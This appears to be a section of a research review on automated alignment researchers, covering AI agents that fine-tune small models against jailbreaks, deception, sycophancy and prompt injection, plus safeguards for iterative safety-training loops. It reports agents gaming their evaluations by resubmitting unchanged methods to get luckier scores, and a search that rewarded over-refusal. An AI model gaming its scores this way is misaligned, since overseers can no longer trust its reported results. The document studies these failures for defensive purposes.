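### Automated alignment researchers

A recent Anthropic project repeated the cycle of training and testing far more often. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, assigned agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 to correct ten kinds of failure in small open models, including jailbreaks, deception and sycophancy (agreeing with users against the evidence). Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. An agent proposed a training method, ran it for about 30 minutes, saw the scores on three to five benchmarks and tried again. Each method started from the original model, so errors could build up across attempts only through the choice of methods,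 not in the model's parameters.

The agents mostly used measured errors at a coarse level. They knew the model's score on each benchmark but never saw the test questions. Of the 1,601 methods they proposed, 94% used data built from templates, 88% used public datasets and 74% used the target model's own answers. The most common ways to shape the examples were filtering (56%) and matched pairs that differ in one respect (55%). Neither requires selecting prompts that the current model failed.

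For deception, the best human proposal did select training prompts by the model's own failures. It sampled the model under pressure and favoured prompts on which the model contradicted its own beliefs. The agents' best method instead paired true and false statements in otherwise identical prompts, and trained the model to affirm the true ones and correct the false ones. It closed 82% of the gap between the original score and a perfect one. Anthropic reports 85% for the agents and 20% for the human researchers. The result shows that a method can work well without mining individual failures. It doesn't show that matched pairs are better than mined failures, because the proposals differed in other ways. The agents also had about 150 scored attempts for each type of failure, while the humans could not revise their ideas.

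Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026) offer some evidence on the other side in *A3*, reporting that their earlier agent for safety fine-tuning outperformed non-adaptive baselines on failures such as sycophancy and jailbreaks.

Chen and colleagues tested the resulting methods on unseen cases in three ways:

- **A hidden benchmark.** For each failure, the agents never saw one benchmark, which came from a different domain or used new scenarios. The top method beat the original model on all ten.
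- **Simulated conversations.** In Petri, an auditing tool, one model invents adversarial scenarios and tries them on the target over several turns. The selected methods reduced the failure in almost every setting.
- **Larger models.** The methods still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large.

The researchers used the hidden benchmark to choose which leading method to test further, so it served as a validation set for that choice. They did not use Petri to select anything in these experiments, so it is the cleaner test. In a later trial, agents built on Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 until its Petri score reached 65%, compared with 72% for the released model. Because those agents were optimising the Petri score itself, the 65% is weaker evidence of how the model would behave in unseen cases.

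The most relevant result for error-directed training comes from runs that optimised a single benchmark. One team optimised a test of prompt injection (instructions hidden in the material a model processes) and closed 70.9% of the gap on it. On two other tests it closed 2.0% and −11.9%, so the model got worse on one of them. Three more teams each optimised one jailbreak benchmark and improved on it, but the average change on the benchmarks they had not used was close to zero. As in the illustration of undetected errors, measured failures fell sharply while unmeasured ones did not. In these runs, though, the unmeasured failures did not grow on average either.

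Refusing more also raised scores on a single benchmark. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that increased over-refusal too much. On HarmBench, the rejected methods closed 80.1% of the gap, while the accepted ones closed 28.6%. In a week-long run on a 32-billion-parameter model, 69 of 73 rejections involved over-refusal. The best rejected version scored 48.0 on safety, compared with 21.6 for the best accepted one. Without the limit on over-refusal, the search would have selected a model that refused more.

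Such limits detect only large changes. A method failed the limit on general abilities only if its score was clearly below the original model's. With 200 to 300 questions per test, that required a drop of roughly 11 to 13 points. The selected methods lowered the instruction-following score on all ten failures, by 9.5 to 12 points on five of them, but all passed the limit.

More optimisation also brought diminishing returns. Chen and colleagues ranked the methods for deception by benchmark score and tested four of them in Petri, where lower scores are safer. A method near the bottom of the ranking scored 8.1, worse than the untrained model's 7.5. One near the middle scored 5.4 and the top-ranked method scored 5.7, a difference within the margin of error. For prompt injection, the mid-ranked method achieved most of the top-ranked method's improvement. These results are only suggestive because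 they cover just four methods for each of two failures, but they give developers a reason to stop optimising once results on unseen cases level off.

### Safeguards

The evidence for keeping real, human-checked data in every round is mostly theoretical but consistent. Even a small constant share of such data limits the error inherited from earlier rounds, and when most new data is synthetic, the original examples should get extra weight. Restarting each round from the same base model, as the automated researchers did, prevents errors from accumulating in the parameters, but they can still accumulate in the training data. Zheng and colleagues' loop already replays earlier safety examples, but none of these studies measured how much replay a safety loop needs.

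The verifier should be independent of the model being trained and should test whether a response is correct, not just well formed. Even an independent verifier, if fixed, passes on its own bias. A developer can estimate that bias by having people label a random sample of both accepted and rejected responses in each round.

Held-out tests should cover both directions of error, come from different sources than the training prompts, and play no part in choosing data or models. Picking the highest score can by itself create an apparent gain. If 150 methods were equally good and each score had a standard error of 2 points, the top-scoring method would appear about 5 points better than it was. In 26 of the 39 cases of cheating that Chen and colleagues found, an agent exploited such noise by resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score. A developer who has used a test to choose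 between models needs a new test for the final check.

The developer should compare each new model with both its predecessor and the original model. If a rule allows over-refusal to rise by one percentage point per round, ten rounds can add ten points without breaking it. The same limit measured from the original model would stop the loop once the total rise exceeded one point.
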